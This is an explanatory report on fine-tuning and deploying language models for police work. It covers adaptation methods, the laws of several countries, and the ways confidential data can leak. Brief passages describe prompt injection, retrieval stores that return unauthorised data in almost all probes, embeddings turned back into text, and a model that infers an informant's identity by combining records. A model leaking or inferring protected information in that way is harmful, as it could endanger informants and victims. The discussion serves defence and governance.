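# Safety Fine-Tuning of Language Models for Police Use: Confidentiality, Reliability and Control

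## What a police language model is and how one is made

A police language model is a general large language model adapted or configured for police work, together with the software around it. A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece at a time. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text, adjusting the billions of numbers inside it (its weights, or parameters) until it predicts well which piece of text comes next. When given a crime report and an instruction to summarise it, the program produces what a summary would plausibly contain. The summary can be fluent but false because nothing in this process checks it against the facts.

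*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 policing tasks in England and Wales that such models could take on within five years, along with 17 risks. It reports that many of the tasks have already reached the trial stage. An officer might ask a model what the codes of practice require before a search. An analyst might use one to condense several intelligence reports into one, and an investigator might use one to turn an interview transcript into a draft witness statement or to draft the case summary that goes with a charging decision. Researchers have also used the models to classify incident logs, the notes that control-room staff and officers type during an incident.

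Debate about these systems centres on three demands. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. Reliability means that outputs are correct, complete and stable enough for the decisions that depend on them. Controllability means that the responsible body can decide what the model does and refuses to do, and can check that it complies.

### Ways to adapt a general model

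Suppose a control-room operator logs a call about a man shouting outside a shop. His sister says he stopped taking his antipsychotic medication last week, and the log ends with his name, address and phone number. The force wants to know whether the log shows signs of mental ill health. There are several ways to get a general model to answer, and they differ most in where the log ends up.

Prompting is the simplest method. The prompt is the text that a user or software gives the model, and here it contains the log, an instruction and perhaps a few worked examples. Prompting does not change the model's weights, so the model retains nothing of the log afterwards. However, the log does pass through the machine that runs the model, and the machine's owner may keep a record of it.

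Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, ran 2,977 incident logs from a British force through a model in this way. They first prompted the model for at most two quotations that might point to mental ill health. If it found any, they prompted it again to grade the evidence as strong, moderate or weak. In the invented log, the quotation would be the sister's remark, and the grade should be strong, because under the instructions any direct mention of psychiatric medication counts as strong evidence.

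Retrieval adds a search step. The force loads its documents into a store, and software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software converts the question too, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and pastes them into the prompt. The log is now in the store, and the software copies it into the prompt whenever a search finds it, for instance when an officer on the way to the same address asks what happened there before. The force can correct or delete the log in the store without changing the model. Calder and colleagues point out that retrieval makes invented content less likely but does not rule it out, since the search may fetch the wrong passage. The store's sensitivity depends on what the force puts in it. *Method for constructing public security industry knowledge base based on large model* (Gao, Ma and colleagues,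 2026), a Chinese patent application, proposes filling one with case files, interrogation records and recordings of calls to the police.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. The force would pair the log with the grade an experienced officer gave it, do the same for thousands of other logs, and adjust the weights until the model's grades match the officers'. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The log then leaves a trace spread across billions of weights, and nobody can find and delete that trace as they could a file.

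Full fine-tuning also takes a lot of computer memory, so most small projects train an adapter instead. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers (matrices) that multiply the incoming signal. Where the original model computes *Wx*, the adapted one computes

*Wx* + (α/r) · *BAx*

Training leaves the matrix *W* fixed and changes only *A* and *B*, two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension r is the adapter's rank. The constant α scales the addition. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 adds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The trace of the log is still stored in weights, but they are the adapter's weights, and the adapter is a small separate file that the force can keep on its own premises, switch off or destroy.

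Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. If the force distilled from its own logs, it would put each log into the teacher's prompt, then train the log and the teacher's answer into the student's weights. If the teacher is a commercial cloud service, the force would be sending its logs to an outside company.

Relins and Birks avoided both problems. They had GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, classify 10,000 examples from reports that the Boston police had already made public. They used its answers to train adapters for Llama 3, a family of models that anyone can download, and then ran the 8-billion-parameter version on the British logs inside a university's secure environment. The British text therefore appeared only in prompts to a locally run model. The force had already blacked out every word that was not on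 an approved list, which removed 81,098 of about 1.18 million words. In the invented log, this would remove the name and phone number but probably leave the sister's remark. The drawback of this approach is that the model learned the task from American reports and then had to apply it to British dispatch shorthand.

### Safety training and the two kinds of fine-tuning

A model trained only to continue text will respond to a request for bomb-making instructions by providing them. Safety training is the developer's original training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and follow rules. It generally begins with supervised examples. People write good answers, including refusals, to a range of requests, and the developer trains the model to reproduce those answers.

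The next stage uses comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a perfect one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer collects many such judgements and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. For a request *x*, a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, training lowers the quantity

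−log σ( β [ log π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) − log π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ] )

Here π is the probability the model being trained assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a departure from the starting model counts. The quantity falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was at the start.

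All of this changes the same weights that a police force later fine-tunes. Domain fine-tuning trains the model on police material so that it does police tasks better. One example would pair the log about the shouting man with the right grade, and the whole set may contain no refusals. Safety fine-tuning is meant to add, keep or restore safe behaviour in an adapted model. Its examples might include an officer's request for an ex-partner's address, paired with a refusal. Some methods also choose which part of the model to work on. *Super digital intelligent police system generation method and program product*, a Chinese patent application, describes a method that starts by measuring which layers react most to safety questions.

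### Why a force would fine-tune at all

The strongest reason to fine-tune a model is that many forces cannot, or will not, send their data to the best models. Relins and Birks could not use a cloud service because their data was too sensitive. They had a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory, which limited them to models of about 12 billion parameters. Even 8 billion parameters would fill the card at the usual 16 bits each, so they stored each one in 4 bits. Models of that size struggled to follow the two-step instructions without fine-tuning, so they trained an adapter to help. The 8-billion-parameter version did far better than those with 3 billion and 1 billion. In China, *基于大模型的公安智能预警系统研究与应用* (张 and 蔡, 2026), by one author from Huawei and one from the Guangdong provincial police, uses distillation and compression to make an early-warning system light enough to deploy.

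Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026), in *DeEscalWild*, tested how far fine-tuning can carry a small model. The model's job was to play the civilian in a simulated encounter, so that a trainee officer has someone to calm down. From 5,000 videos on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook they kept 1,500 real encounters, transcribed and anonymised them, and set 150 aside for testing. On the others they trained adapters for five models of under 4 billion parameters, using one consumer graphics card. Two large language models then scored the realism of the answers out of 100:

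| Model | Realism, judge 1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Realism, judge 2 (GPT-5.4) | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion), before fine-tuning | 35.4 | 34.8 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion), fine-tuned | 62.1 | 60.8 | 0.38 |
| Falcon 3 (3 billion), fine-tuned | 48.7 | 47.5 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with examples in the prompt | 55.4 | 54.1 | 3.50 |

Two human specialists also rated the fine-tuned Qwen highest, at 4.28 out of 5, compared with 3.90 for Gemini, Google's larger general model. They rated answers from 12 scenarios without knowing which model had produced them.

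A small model can therefore beat a larger one at a police task, but this task suits fine-tuning unusually well because much of what the model lacked was a realistic way of speaking. When ordered to step out of the car, the original Qwen answered "I am afraid I cannot comply with that request", and the fine-tuned one answered "I ain't getting out!" Fine-tuning on 1,350 transcripts might not do as much for a model that has to set out the elements of an offence. Hasan and colleagues did not fine-tune a large model, so they cannot show that small models gain more from fine-tuning than large ones. The popular view that they do is plausible, since a large model already follows most instructions, but testing it would require fine-tuning models of both sizes. Their scores also measure only whether the civilian sounds real, and they acknowledge that they do not know whether officers learn anything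 from the exercise.

Hasan and colleagues attribute Falcon's weak performance to stronger RLHF, which they think made the model less responsive to the new material. If they are right, the training that keeps a model polite and compliant also hinders some legitimate police uses, and a force has a reason to want less of it.

*A Domain-Adapted Pipeline for Structured Information Extraction from Police Incident Announcements* (2025) covers a task closer to casework, turning Chinese police notices into structured records. It reports that mid-sized models with LoRA adapters matched or beat larger ones, and that fine-tuning combined with careful prompting worked better than either alone.

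Calder and colleagues, by contrast, expect most police tools to run on commercial general models, and they call fine-tuning for policing rare. The studies by Relins and Birks and by Hasan and colleagues are exceptions, but both are academic, which rather supports the point. Calder and colleagues also write that large models can now rival fine-tuned ones on various complex tasks through prompting alone. They cite other work for this and do not test it on police tasks, and the fine-tuned models they have in mind seem to be from an older, smaller generation. However, they also mention that a language model used to correct automatic transcripts, for instance by assigning each sentence to the right speaker, can add new errors if it has not been fine-tuned for the job.

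It seems reasonable, then, for a force that may lawfully use a large commercial model to try prompting first. A force confined to its own network has a better case for fine-tuning, though it may lack the data. In Asia Today's *AI가 보고서 쓰고, 경찰은 출동한다*, an official responsible for AI services at South Korea's police agency described the problem. Raw records are full of personal information, so developers train on de-identified text, and the resulting model often performs poorly. Staff then turn to the big technology companies' services, where they may leak the information that de-identification was meant to protect.

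### Who uses what in late 2026

In Britain the main development is PoliceAI, a national centre that the government launched in June. It is a coordinating body, not itself a tool, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence*. The Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* says the centre has £75 million over three years and will pilot AI tools that help officers triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence in up to 10 forces during 2026–27. All forces are to get the tools in 2027. An earlier announcement, techUK's *New national AI policing centre set to help forces benefit from technology*, put the funding at £115 million and said there would be a public register of what each force uses. Hertfordshire's police force has tried a tool called ADA that drafts witness statements.

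Evidence from China comes largely from tenders, patents and admiring press reports. Two tenders from the Shanghai police (上海市公安局) describe planned systems and do not prove use. The first, *公安人口管理信息应用（2026年升级改造）用户需求书*, covers a retrieval assistant for household-registration questions, and the second covers a legal language model for case files. In Huaibei, a city in Anhui province, officers built their own anti-fraud assistant, spent two months sorting more than 10,000 documents for it, and advertised it with QR codes on neighbourhood noticeboards. The provincial news site's profile of its lead developer, 安徽新闻网's *【榜样】数智警务守护一方平安* (2026), does not name the underlying model. It also reports that police stopped a man from handing 960,000 yuan to fraudsters after a "warning model" detected his withdrawals, but that may well have been a different kind of program. National guidance, CAC and NDRC's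 *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), recommends no particular model to government bodies. In the related field of emergency management, China Daily (2025) reports a nationwide system built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

American sources are mostly commercial. In *Policing with a digital partner*, an article on a trade site, police commander Caliento mentions companies that are rolling out report writing from body-worn cameras. Mark43 (2026), a software vendor, advertises report-writing and briefing tools inside agencies' existing systems. Police1's *Shadow AI risks in policing* (2026), sponsored by another vendor, warns about officers using public AI tools without formal oversight. These sources are better evidence of what is on sale and what vendors worry about than of how many departments use these tools.

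South Korea is a clearer example of a closed system at scale. In November 2025 its police gave 36,000 investigators an assistant that drafts warrant applications, summarises statements and finds precedents. The journalist 이 reports in *압수수색 영장 경찰이 쓴 게 아니었어?* that it uses EXAONE, a Korean model, and runs only on the internal network because the police feared leaks of investigative secrets through services like ChatGPT. Officers disagree about how useful it is. One consults it for precedents as readily as a search engine, while a head of investigations prefers his own warrant drafts and found it little help when he asked where witnesses' statements differed. The head of the police task force on the system concedes that keeping it closed has left it short of training data.

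## Are police requirements stricter than those of other fields?

The police of Nantong, in the Chinese province of Jiangsu, write that police systems have "extremely high requirements for data security, model reliability and behavior controllability" compared with other fields. The claim appears in their patent application *Super digital intelligent police system generation method and program product*, filed in February 2026 and made public in May. They warn that a force that uses a general model directly, or after only simple fine-tuning, risks harmful content, leaks of confidential information and misleading answers if someone maliciously steers the model.

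The patent application's background section names no other field and gives no evidence for the comparison. This is not unusual, since a background section mainly has to show that someone needs the invention.

"Stricter" could mean that the law requires more of police systems, that police forces require more when they buy and run them, or only that police systems should be treated more strictly than they are now. For police language models, one of these is often true when another is not.

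### The argument for stricter treatment

A reasonable version of the argument goes like this:

1. Police often collect data without the consent of the people it describes, and some of it would endanger informants, witnesses or victims if it got out.
2. What a police model writes can feed into arrests, charges and evidence.
3. People under investigation have a motive to tamper with the result.
4. The user wields state power, including the power to detain people and to use force.
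5. So police models need stricter confidentiality, reliability and control than models in other fields.

All four premises are true of policing. But the conclusion follows only if they apply more strongly to policing than to medicine, finance and defence, which is harder to show.

Medicine differs from policing on consent more than finance does. Someone who calls an ambulance usually wants the paramedic to know what they have taken, while someone reported to the police by a neighbour may not know that the report exists. But money-laundering law also requires banks to collect identity documents, and US law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported their transactions as suspicious.

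Danger to informants is a better argument for stricter police requirements. A leak that exposes an informant can give a violent person a reason to look for them, which a leaked diagnosis rarely does, even if it loses someone their job or marriage. Military and intelligence agencies have the same problem with their own sources. The danger also applies to only a small part of the information police hold. It justifies very strict rules for informant files and for the new address of a woman who has left a violent partner, but much less strict rules for a report of a stolen bicycle.

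Police data often is health data, which weakens the objection that health data is at least as intimate. The invented call about the man shouting outside a shop included his sister's remark that he had stopped taking his antipsychotic medication. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, would protect that remark if an American hospital recorded it, but generally not if an American police control room did, even though it is equally private in both places, because HIPAA binds health-care providers, insurers and their contractors.

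The argument that police errors can lead to wrongful arrests and charges has a similar weakness, since medical errors kill, sometimes within minutes. A wrong police report can still do serious damage. Jon Peha writes in *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that officers use reports to refresh their memories before testifying months or years later, insurers use them to settle liability, and investigators use them when someone accuses an officer of misconduct. He warns that a bad report could lead to an innocent person being charged while the actual criminal goes unnoticed.

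Policing does seem to differ from other fields in how errors come to light. A patient who gets the wrong drug often gets worse, which gives a doctor a reason to look again. When a man pleads guilty because of a wrong report, nothing similar prompts a second look, and he may be the only person who knows the report is wrong. The Kiowa County Press commentary *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice* puts the share of American cases that rely on plea bargaining at more than 95%, so there may never be an occasion to check an AI-written report against what happened. The figure covers only the United States, and the defence may still have watched the recording before a plea. Even so, weak checking afterwards seems a better argument for stricter reliability requirements than the claim that police errors are worse than a surgeon's.

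The motive to tamper is the weakest reason to treat policing as special. Banks face attacks from fraudsters every day, and armed forces face attacks from hostile states, which have far more resources than a burglary suspect. Policing does have an unusual insider problem, because officers may write reports that describe their own conduct.

The clearest difference between policing and medicine or finance is state power. A patient can usually ask for a second opinion, and a rejected borrower can try another lender, but a suspect cannot choose another police force. There are exceptions, such as compulsory psychiatric treatment, and armed forces wield more force than any police department. Some legislators seem to accept this distinction. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026), a review by the research organisation CNA, notes that the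 Texas AI act's bans on social scoring and on identifying people from biometric data apply mainly to government bodies. Private companies face weaker obligations in these areas.

It may also be more useful to compare individual uses than whole fields. In *Research on large model security risk assessment system based on business scenarios*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose grading a model's risk by its role in a particular piece of work and by the rules of the sector and region. They tested the method on a model for the electricity industry. Under this approach, a police anti-fraud chatbot on a neighbourhood noticeboard would get a very different rating from a police tool that searches informant files.

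### Secrecy rules

The main American rules, set out in the FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024), protect criminal justice information, which is roughly the fingerprints, criminal histories and other records that forces get through the FBI's systems. Under version 6.0, a force must review its risk assessment every quarter, scan for weaknesses at least monthly and fix critical ones within 15 days. At least every three years, forces must audit outside suppliers that have access to the system, and they must have the authority to inspect suppliers' premises unannounced.

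Supplier staff who can see unencrypted records need fingerprint-based background checks. The FBI gives an example in which these checks are unnecessary because the force alone holds the encryption keys. That arrangement will often be little help with a language model, which has to work on readable text. A force that sends records to a cloud model would need some other guarantee that the supplier's staff cannot see them.

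Version 6.1 replaced this text on 26 June 2026. According to the California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin* (2026), forces must now report a suspected breach immediately instead of waiting for confirmation, and the minimum strength of encryption keys appears to rise from 128 to 256 bits. None of the changes in the bulletin concerns AI. Enforcement can lag behind the rules. The Texas Department of Public Safety's undated page *CJIS Policy & Documents* lists version 5.9.5, from July 2024, as the one auditors use throughout the state.

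HIPAA also requires safeguards and supplier contracts, but not national fingerprint checks or supplier audits every three years. American police rules are therefore stricter than medical ones about who may handle the data. They also seem stricter than the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act, which makes financial companies protect customer information and supervise their suppliers.

Yet the FBI's advisory board rates criminal justice information only "moderate". The US government uses three ratings, low, moderate and high, and reserves high for information whose breach could have severe or catastrophic effects, such as loss of life. Defence contractors must protect controlled unclassified information, which ranks below official secrets, at the moderate level or above, and classified information gets more protection still. The moderate rating is hard to reconcile with the argument about endangered informants.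 One explanation is that the policy mainly covers records shared through the FBI, so a force's own informant files may fall outside it and need stronger protection.

The European Union's Law Enforcement Directive (2016) governs personal data that police use to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. It requires automated systems to log who looked up or disclosed data, when, and why. The EU's general data protection law, which covers hospitals and banks, has no equally explicit rule on logs. Each country must write the directive into its own law, so the details vary.

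China grades computer systems from 1 to 5 by the damage a failure would do. The Shanghai police want their new case system to meet level 3. China's 2018 rules for internet hospitals also require level 3, so by this measure a major police case system needs the same level of protection as an online clinic. Some police data gets more protection under the state secrets law, which was revised in 2024. The law covers secret matters in criminal investigations, defence, diplomacy and the economy, and it forbids connecting systems that hold state secrets to the internet. These stricter rules depend on whether data is classified, and other fields can hold classified data too.

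### Proof before use

Medicine is the strongest counterexample to the claim that police require stricter proof than other fields. In the United States, software for diagnosing disease often needs Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review before a company can sell it. For high-risk devices, the company must show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. For most medium-risk devices, it must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which is less demanding than it sounds and may not involve a clinical trial.

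No comparable American regulator approves language models for police use. According to the Federation of American Scientists, more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies each decide for themselves, and they lack the expertise and resources to judge whether a product suits them. Some vendors claim that their tools cut report-writing time by 80% to 90%, but Peha considers both the benefits and the risks poorly understood. He proposes a research and evaluation programme inside the Department of Justice that would inform agencies but leave the choice to them.

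A defender of the claim can fairly reply that this compares unlike things. The medical counterpart of a tool that drafts police reports is one that drafts a doctor's notes. American device law excludes much administrative and record-keeping software, so a note-drafting tool generally needs no FDA approval either. But this reply only covers drafting. A program that compares statements and marks contradictions for an investigator is closer to diagnostic software, and the police version is easier to bring to market.

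The FBI's policy requires developers to test their systems, repeat the tests after changes and correct the flaws they find. But these tests concern security and privacy controls, so a program could pass them all and still attribute a remark to the wrong witness.

The EU has adopted stricter rules but postponed them to 2 December 2027. The AI Act (2024) treats certain police uses as high-risk, including systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence, estimate someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, or profile people during an investigation. Their makers will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, and design for accuracy and human oversight. The high-risk list does not specifically include drafting statements or summarising files, so many police language models may not be covered.

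The same list includes software that scores people's creditworthiness or ranks emergency patients, which suggests that EU legislators saw no reason to regulate policing more strictly than finance or medicine. Makers of software for the listed police uses will also assess their own compliance, whereas EU medical device law generally requires an independent assessment of diagnostic software. The Act is stricter on policing than on defence, because it excludes systems used solely for military or national security purposes.

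China's 2023 rules on generative AI exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so they generally do not cover a police model on an internal network. The model must still pass any security tests that its protection grade requires.

Banking is somewhere in between. No American regulator licenses a credit model before a bank uses it, but supervisors have long issued guidance on validating models and can examine how a bank manages its models. Few police forces have an outside examiner with that kind of expertise.

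### Telling the people affected

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons, and a lender cannot withhold them by saying that its model is too complicated to explain. There is no general equivalent for police systems, but two states have passed laws on police reports written with the help of AI, and those laws are in some ways stricter than the rules for a doctor's notes.

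The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 180* came first. It requires a disclaimer on any police report or other law enforcement record that generative AI wrote wholly or partly, and the author must certify that they checked it for accuracy. Agencies must also have a policy on which tools and tasks they permit, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180 (Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence)*, which gives 7 May 2025 as the effective date.

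California's Senate Bill 524 took effect on 1 January 2026. As Felix and colleagues explain, a report must name the AI program used, and the officer must sign it and verify the facts. The agency must keep the first AI draft and a record of who used the program and which footage or audio it drew on, so a defence lawyer could in principle compare the draft with the final report and see what the officer changed. The law also bars suppliers from selling, sharing or reusing police data, except for the agency's purposes or under a court order.

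California requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report. This is a stricter duty than federal privacy law puts on hospitals, because HIPAA has no such rule for clinical notes. According to a law firm's summary, *SB 524*, this narrow duty applies when AI automatically drafts a report's narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It does not cover a model that searches case files or condenses intelligence reports.

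Neither law requires anyone to show that the software works. Both rely on an officer to read the draft carefully, but an officer who uses the tool to save time has a reason to read quickly.

Police also have exemptions that hospitals and lenders mostly lack. Under the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, people have a right to know that police hold data about them and to see it, but a country may let its forces delay, limit or refuse this to avoid obstructing an investigation. The AI Act will put high-risk police systems in a part of the EU's register that the public cannot read. China's personal information law (2021) generally requires state bodies to tell people when processing their data, unless telling them would impede official duties.

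In the United States, for example, the Department of Justice listed 315 AI entries in its 2025 inventory, 188 of them active. It acknowledged that the inventory was incomplete because it had withheld some information, and outsiders cannot tell how much is missing. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that law enforcement accounted for 62% of the deployed uses.

Supporters of these exemptions can fairly argue that confidentiality and openness conflict in police work. Warning a suspect that a model is reading his messages would ruin the investigation, and full disclosure might identify an informant. These risks justify hiding the details of a case, often only for a time. They are a much weaker reason to hide which products a force has bought or how often those products make mistakes, since a force could publish an error rate without naming anyone.

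The Utah Legislature's bill *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required agencies to post their generative AI policies publicly. It passed the Senate 28 to 0 in February, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). The House sent it back in March without passing it.

The table compares the main rules. The two bottom rows are the medical and financial comparisons.

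| Rules | Secrecy | Proof before use | What affected people learn | Exemptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI security policy | Staff screening, encryption, supplier audits at least every three years | Tests of security and privacy controls | Not its main subject | No fingerprint checks where the supplier cannot read the data |
| EU AI Act | Cybersecurity duties for high-risk systems | Maker's own assessment, from 2 December 2027 | Notice, within the limits of the Law Enforcement Directive | Police entries in the register are not public; military and national security uses are excluded |
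| EU Law Enforcement Directive | Security measures and access logs | Impact assessment for high-risk data processing | Notice and a right of access | Countries may let forces delay, limit or refuse both |
| California, Senate Bill 524 | Limits on suppliers' use of data | None | AI use and the program's name, stated on the report | Covers only narratives drafted from recordings or dictation |
| Utah, S.B. 180 | Left largely to other rules | None; the author certifies accuracy | A disclaimer on the report | Attempt to require publication of AI policies failed |
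| China, graded protection and state secrets law | Controls by grade; systems with state secrets stay off the internet | Security tests by grade | Notice under the personal information law | No notice where it would impede official duties |
| US medicine, HIPAA and device law | Safeguards and supplier contracts | FDA review for many diagnostic products | Access to records; notice of breaches | Much administrative software needs no FDA review |
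| US lending, Gramm–Leach–Bliley and Equal Credit Opportunity Acts | Safeguards and supplier supervision | Guidance from supervisors, no licence | Specific reasons for a refusal | Reports of suspicious transactions stay secret |

### What the Shanghai police ask for

Laws set a minimum, and a police force can ask its suppliers for more. The Shanghai police's specification for the 2026 upgrade of their case system is a good test because it describes both an ordinary computer system and a legal language model.

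The model would have a lot of influence. It would summarise cases, draw up timelines, and look for contradictions of time, place or behaviour in interview records. It would draft documents for coercive measures, such as detention and bail, and suggest how severe an administrative penalty should be. In cases of dangerous driving, theft and intentional injury, it would extract key facts and show them to the officer preparing a coercive measure and to the superior who approves it. Officers could tick some of these facts by hand. The model would also monitor the police, for instance by looking for cases in which officers imposed a fine when they should have pursued a criminal charge.

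Section 3.4, on information security, is mostly precise. It cites the national standard for level-3 protection, GB/T 22239-2018, and sets equipment requirements that a tester could measure. Each main firewall must handle at least 30 million simultaneous connections and 680,000 new ones per second. The database audit system must process 50,000 queries per second at peak, and the log audit system must accept at least 35 sources.

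Clause 3.3.3.6.4, on security hardening of the language model, is very different. It requires a "safety prompt" mechanism to control content, which presumably means standing instructions that the software gives the model with each request, and greater robustness against attacks, so that outputs are safe and compliant and the system runs stably. The clause does not list the attacks, define a safe output or say how many failures are acceptable. A supplier could claim to meet the safety-prompt requirement by adding one paragraph of instructions to the prompt.

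Clause 4.1.3, on the performance of the intelligent models, is circular. It requires the models to meet the performance requirements of traffic-enforcement voice analysis, emergency-call analysis and the legal department's applications, but gives no figure for any of them. Elsewhere, the specification requires remote-interview software to save the record automatically every 30 seconds. The police could therefore reject that software for saving every 40 seconds, but clause 4.1.3 contains no figure they could use to reject a model that misses half the contradictions between two witnesses.

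The acceptance rules help only a little. Before the police accept the system, it must pass a security assessment, a software test and a cryptography assessment, have no remaining vulnerabilities, and complete a one-month trial without abnormalities. The software test might cover the model's accuracy if the test plan calls for it. The specification also gives known weaknesses as a reason to refuse acceptance, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input field. It does not mention prompt injection there, the corresponding attack in which a language model treats text in a document as an instruction.

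It would be unfair to blame the specification's missing figures on carelessness peculiar to Shanghai, because engineers have decades of experience in specifying firewalls and very little in specifying how a model should read a witness statement. The bidder's proposal or the final contract may also contain these figures. But if police requirements for reliability were extremely high in practice, one would expect to find them in a performance clause.

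### How far the claim holds

Police confidentiality requirements are partly stricter in law than those of other fields, and largely stricter in practice. American police suppliers face fingerprint checks and regular audits that HIPAA does not require, and the EU directive is unusually explicit about logs. But China's graded protection scheme puts the Shanghai police system at the same level as an internet hospital, and defence secrets get stronger protection than ordinary police records everywhere. In practice, police forces often treat their data as special. South Korea's police kept their assistant on an internal network, which limited its training data, and the Shanghai police require background checks on the contractor's on-site staff as well as level-3 protection. But hospitals and banks also run closed systems, and no study seems to have measured whether police leak less.

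Stricter reliability requirements for police are mainly an ideal. None of the police rules in the table sets an accuracy level that a language model must reach before officers use it, whereas a diagnostic product may have to satisfy the FDA. The EU directive comes closest to a standard for content, because it requires police to separate facts from personal assessments as far as possible. A summary that presented an officer's suspicion as fact would work against that. CPSDBench tests language models on police tasks in Chinese, but none of these rules requires a passing score on it or any similar test.

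Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told officers not to use AI to write reports for now because it might compromise cases, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigns on this issue. That is stricter than any accuracy threshold, but it is one county's decision and gives a supplier no standard to meet.

In at least some places, the law controls police use of AI more tightly than most private use. The EU already bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, Texas bans some government uses of AI, and California requires a signature, a saved draft and an audit trail. But none of these laws specifies which requests from an officer a police model must refuse, so that depends on the force's configuration and the supplier's usage policy. The Shanghai clause on safety prompts suggests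 that a force may not specify it either. Where exemptions keep a system off public registers, outsiders have less chance to check it than a rejected borrower has to question a loan decision.

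## Confidentiality: how a police model can leak information

Confidentiality applies inside a police force as well as outside it, because few officers are entitled to see its most sensitive files. A burglary detective, for example, is not allowed to read the informant register. A model that shows the detective an informant's name has leaked it, even if nobody outside the force sees it.

Privacy is broader than confidentiality. A police force that collects a protest group's messages without good reason intrudes on the group's privacy, however carefully it guards them. Security engineers usually group confidentiality with integrity, which means that nobody has altered the information without authority, and availability, which means that people entitled to the information can get it when they need it. These aims can conflict. If a permission check stops an officer from learning that the man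 at the next address owns a shotgun, it keeps the information confidential but makes it unavailable to someone who needs it.

### Four routes out

Police information can leak through a language model in four ways. An outside supplier may receive it, someone may find it in the prompts and files around the model, the model may have memorised it in training, or someone may work it out by combining harmless facts.

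A force that pastes an incident log into a cloud service, as a Derbyshire detective allegedly did with case data and Microsoft's Copilot, has to trust the supplier's staff, record-keeping and defences against intruders. Rules like the FBI's on screening suppliers' staff address this risk. Fine-tuning through a supplier can expose more data, because the force hands over thousands of records at once. 刘 and 程's *A Data Privacy Protection Method for LLM Fine-Tuning Based on Embedding Perturbation* proposes that the data's owner add random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, before sending them. But suppliers often keep their own model's embeddings secret, so the owner has to use those of an open model, and the mismatch makes the noise more damaging. The method aligns the two sets of embeddings and adjusts the noise to each word's importance. 刘 and 程 report better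 results than earlier methods at the same level of privacy, though these may still be worse than the results of training on text without noise.

Even when a model runs on the force's own computers, copies of confidential text also build up in conversation histories, server logs and the store that retrieval searches. Retrieval ranks documents by how well they match the question, so a question about a family may bring up an informant's report on them. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) put several organisations' documents in one store and found that searches without a permission check returned another organisation's data in 98% to 100% of their probes. They also warn that a conversation can keep text after the user has lost the right to see it, and that a model's tools may run with the software's permissions instead of the user's. An outsider might exploit either weakness through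 prompt injection.

The passages can also be read from the store itself, even though it holds them as lists of numbers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites work that turned such lists back into most of the original text. It adds that early releases of several databases of this kind had no login check.

Memorisation is the least visible route, because no file contains the leaked text. A model can also reveal a secret that was never written down, by inferring it from several records. Suppose a drug squad's expenses show cash payments on alternate Fridays, a duty roster shows the same two officers out on those evenings, and a custody log shows that one of them had a certain man released without charge in March. Together, these records suggest that the man may be a paid informant. Many staff may be entitled to read each file, so a permission check would allow access to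 all three. A model that searches and summarises could combine them in seconds, whereas a person would have needed time and a reason to look. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this risk on police records.

### How a record gets into the weights

The training program goes through text one short piece, or token, at a time. At each token, it computes the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

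In the log about the man shouting outside the shop, the words "police attended" have a small loss, because thousands of other logs have already made them likely. His phone number is much harder to predict. A model that can only guess gives each digit a probability of about 1/10, so the loss is about 2.3 per digit, or about 14 for the last six. Learning general rules about incident logs won't lower this loss. It falls only if the weights come to encode this particular number, and a large loss tends to produce a large adjustment to the weights. If the same man's number is logged in ten incidents, every pass through the data adjusts the weights towards it ten times.

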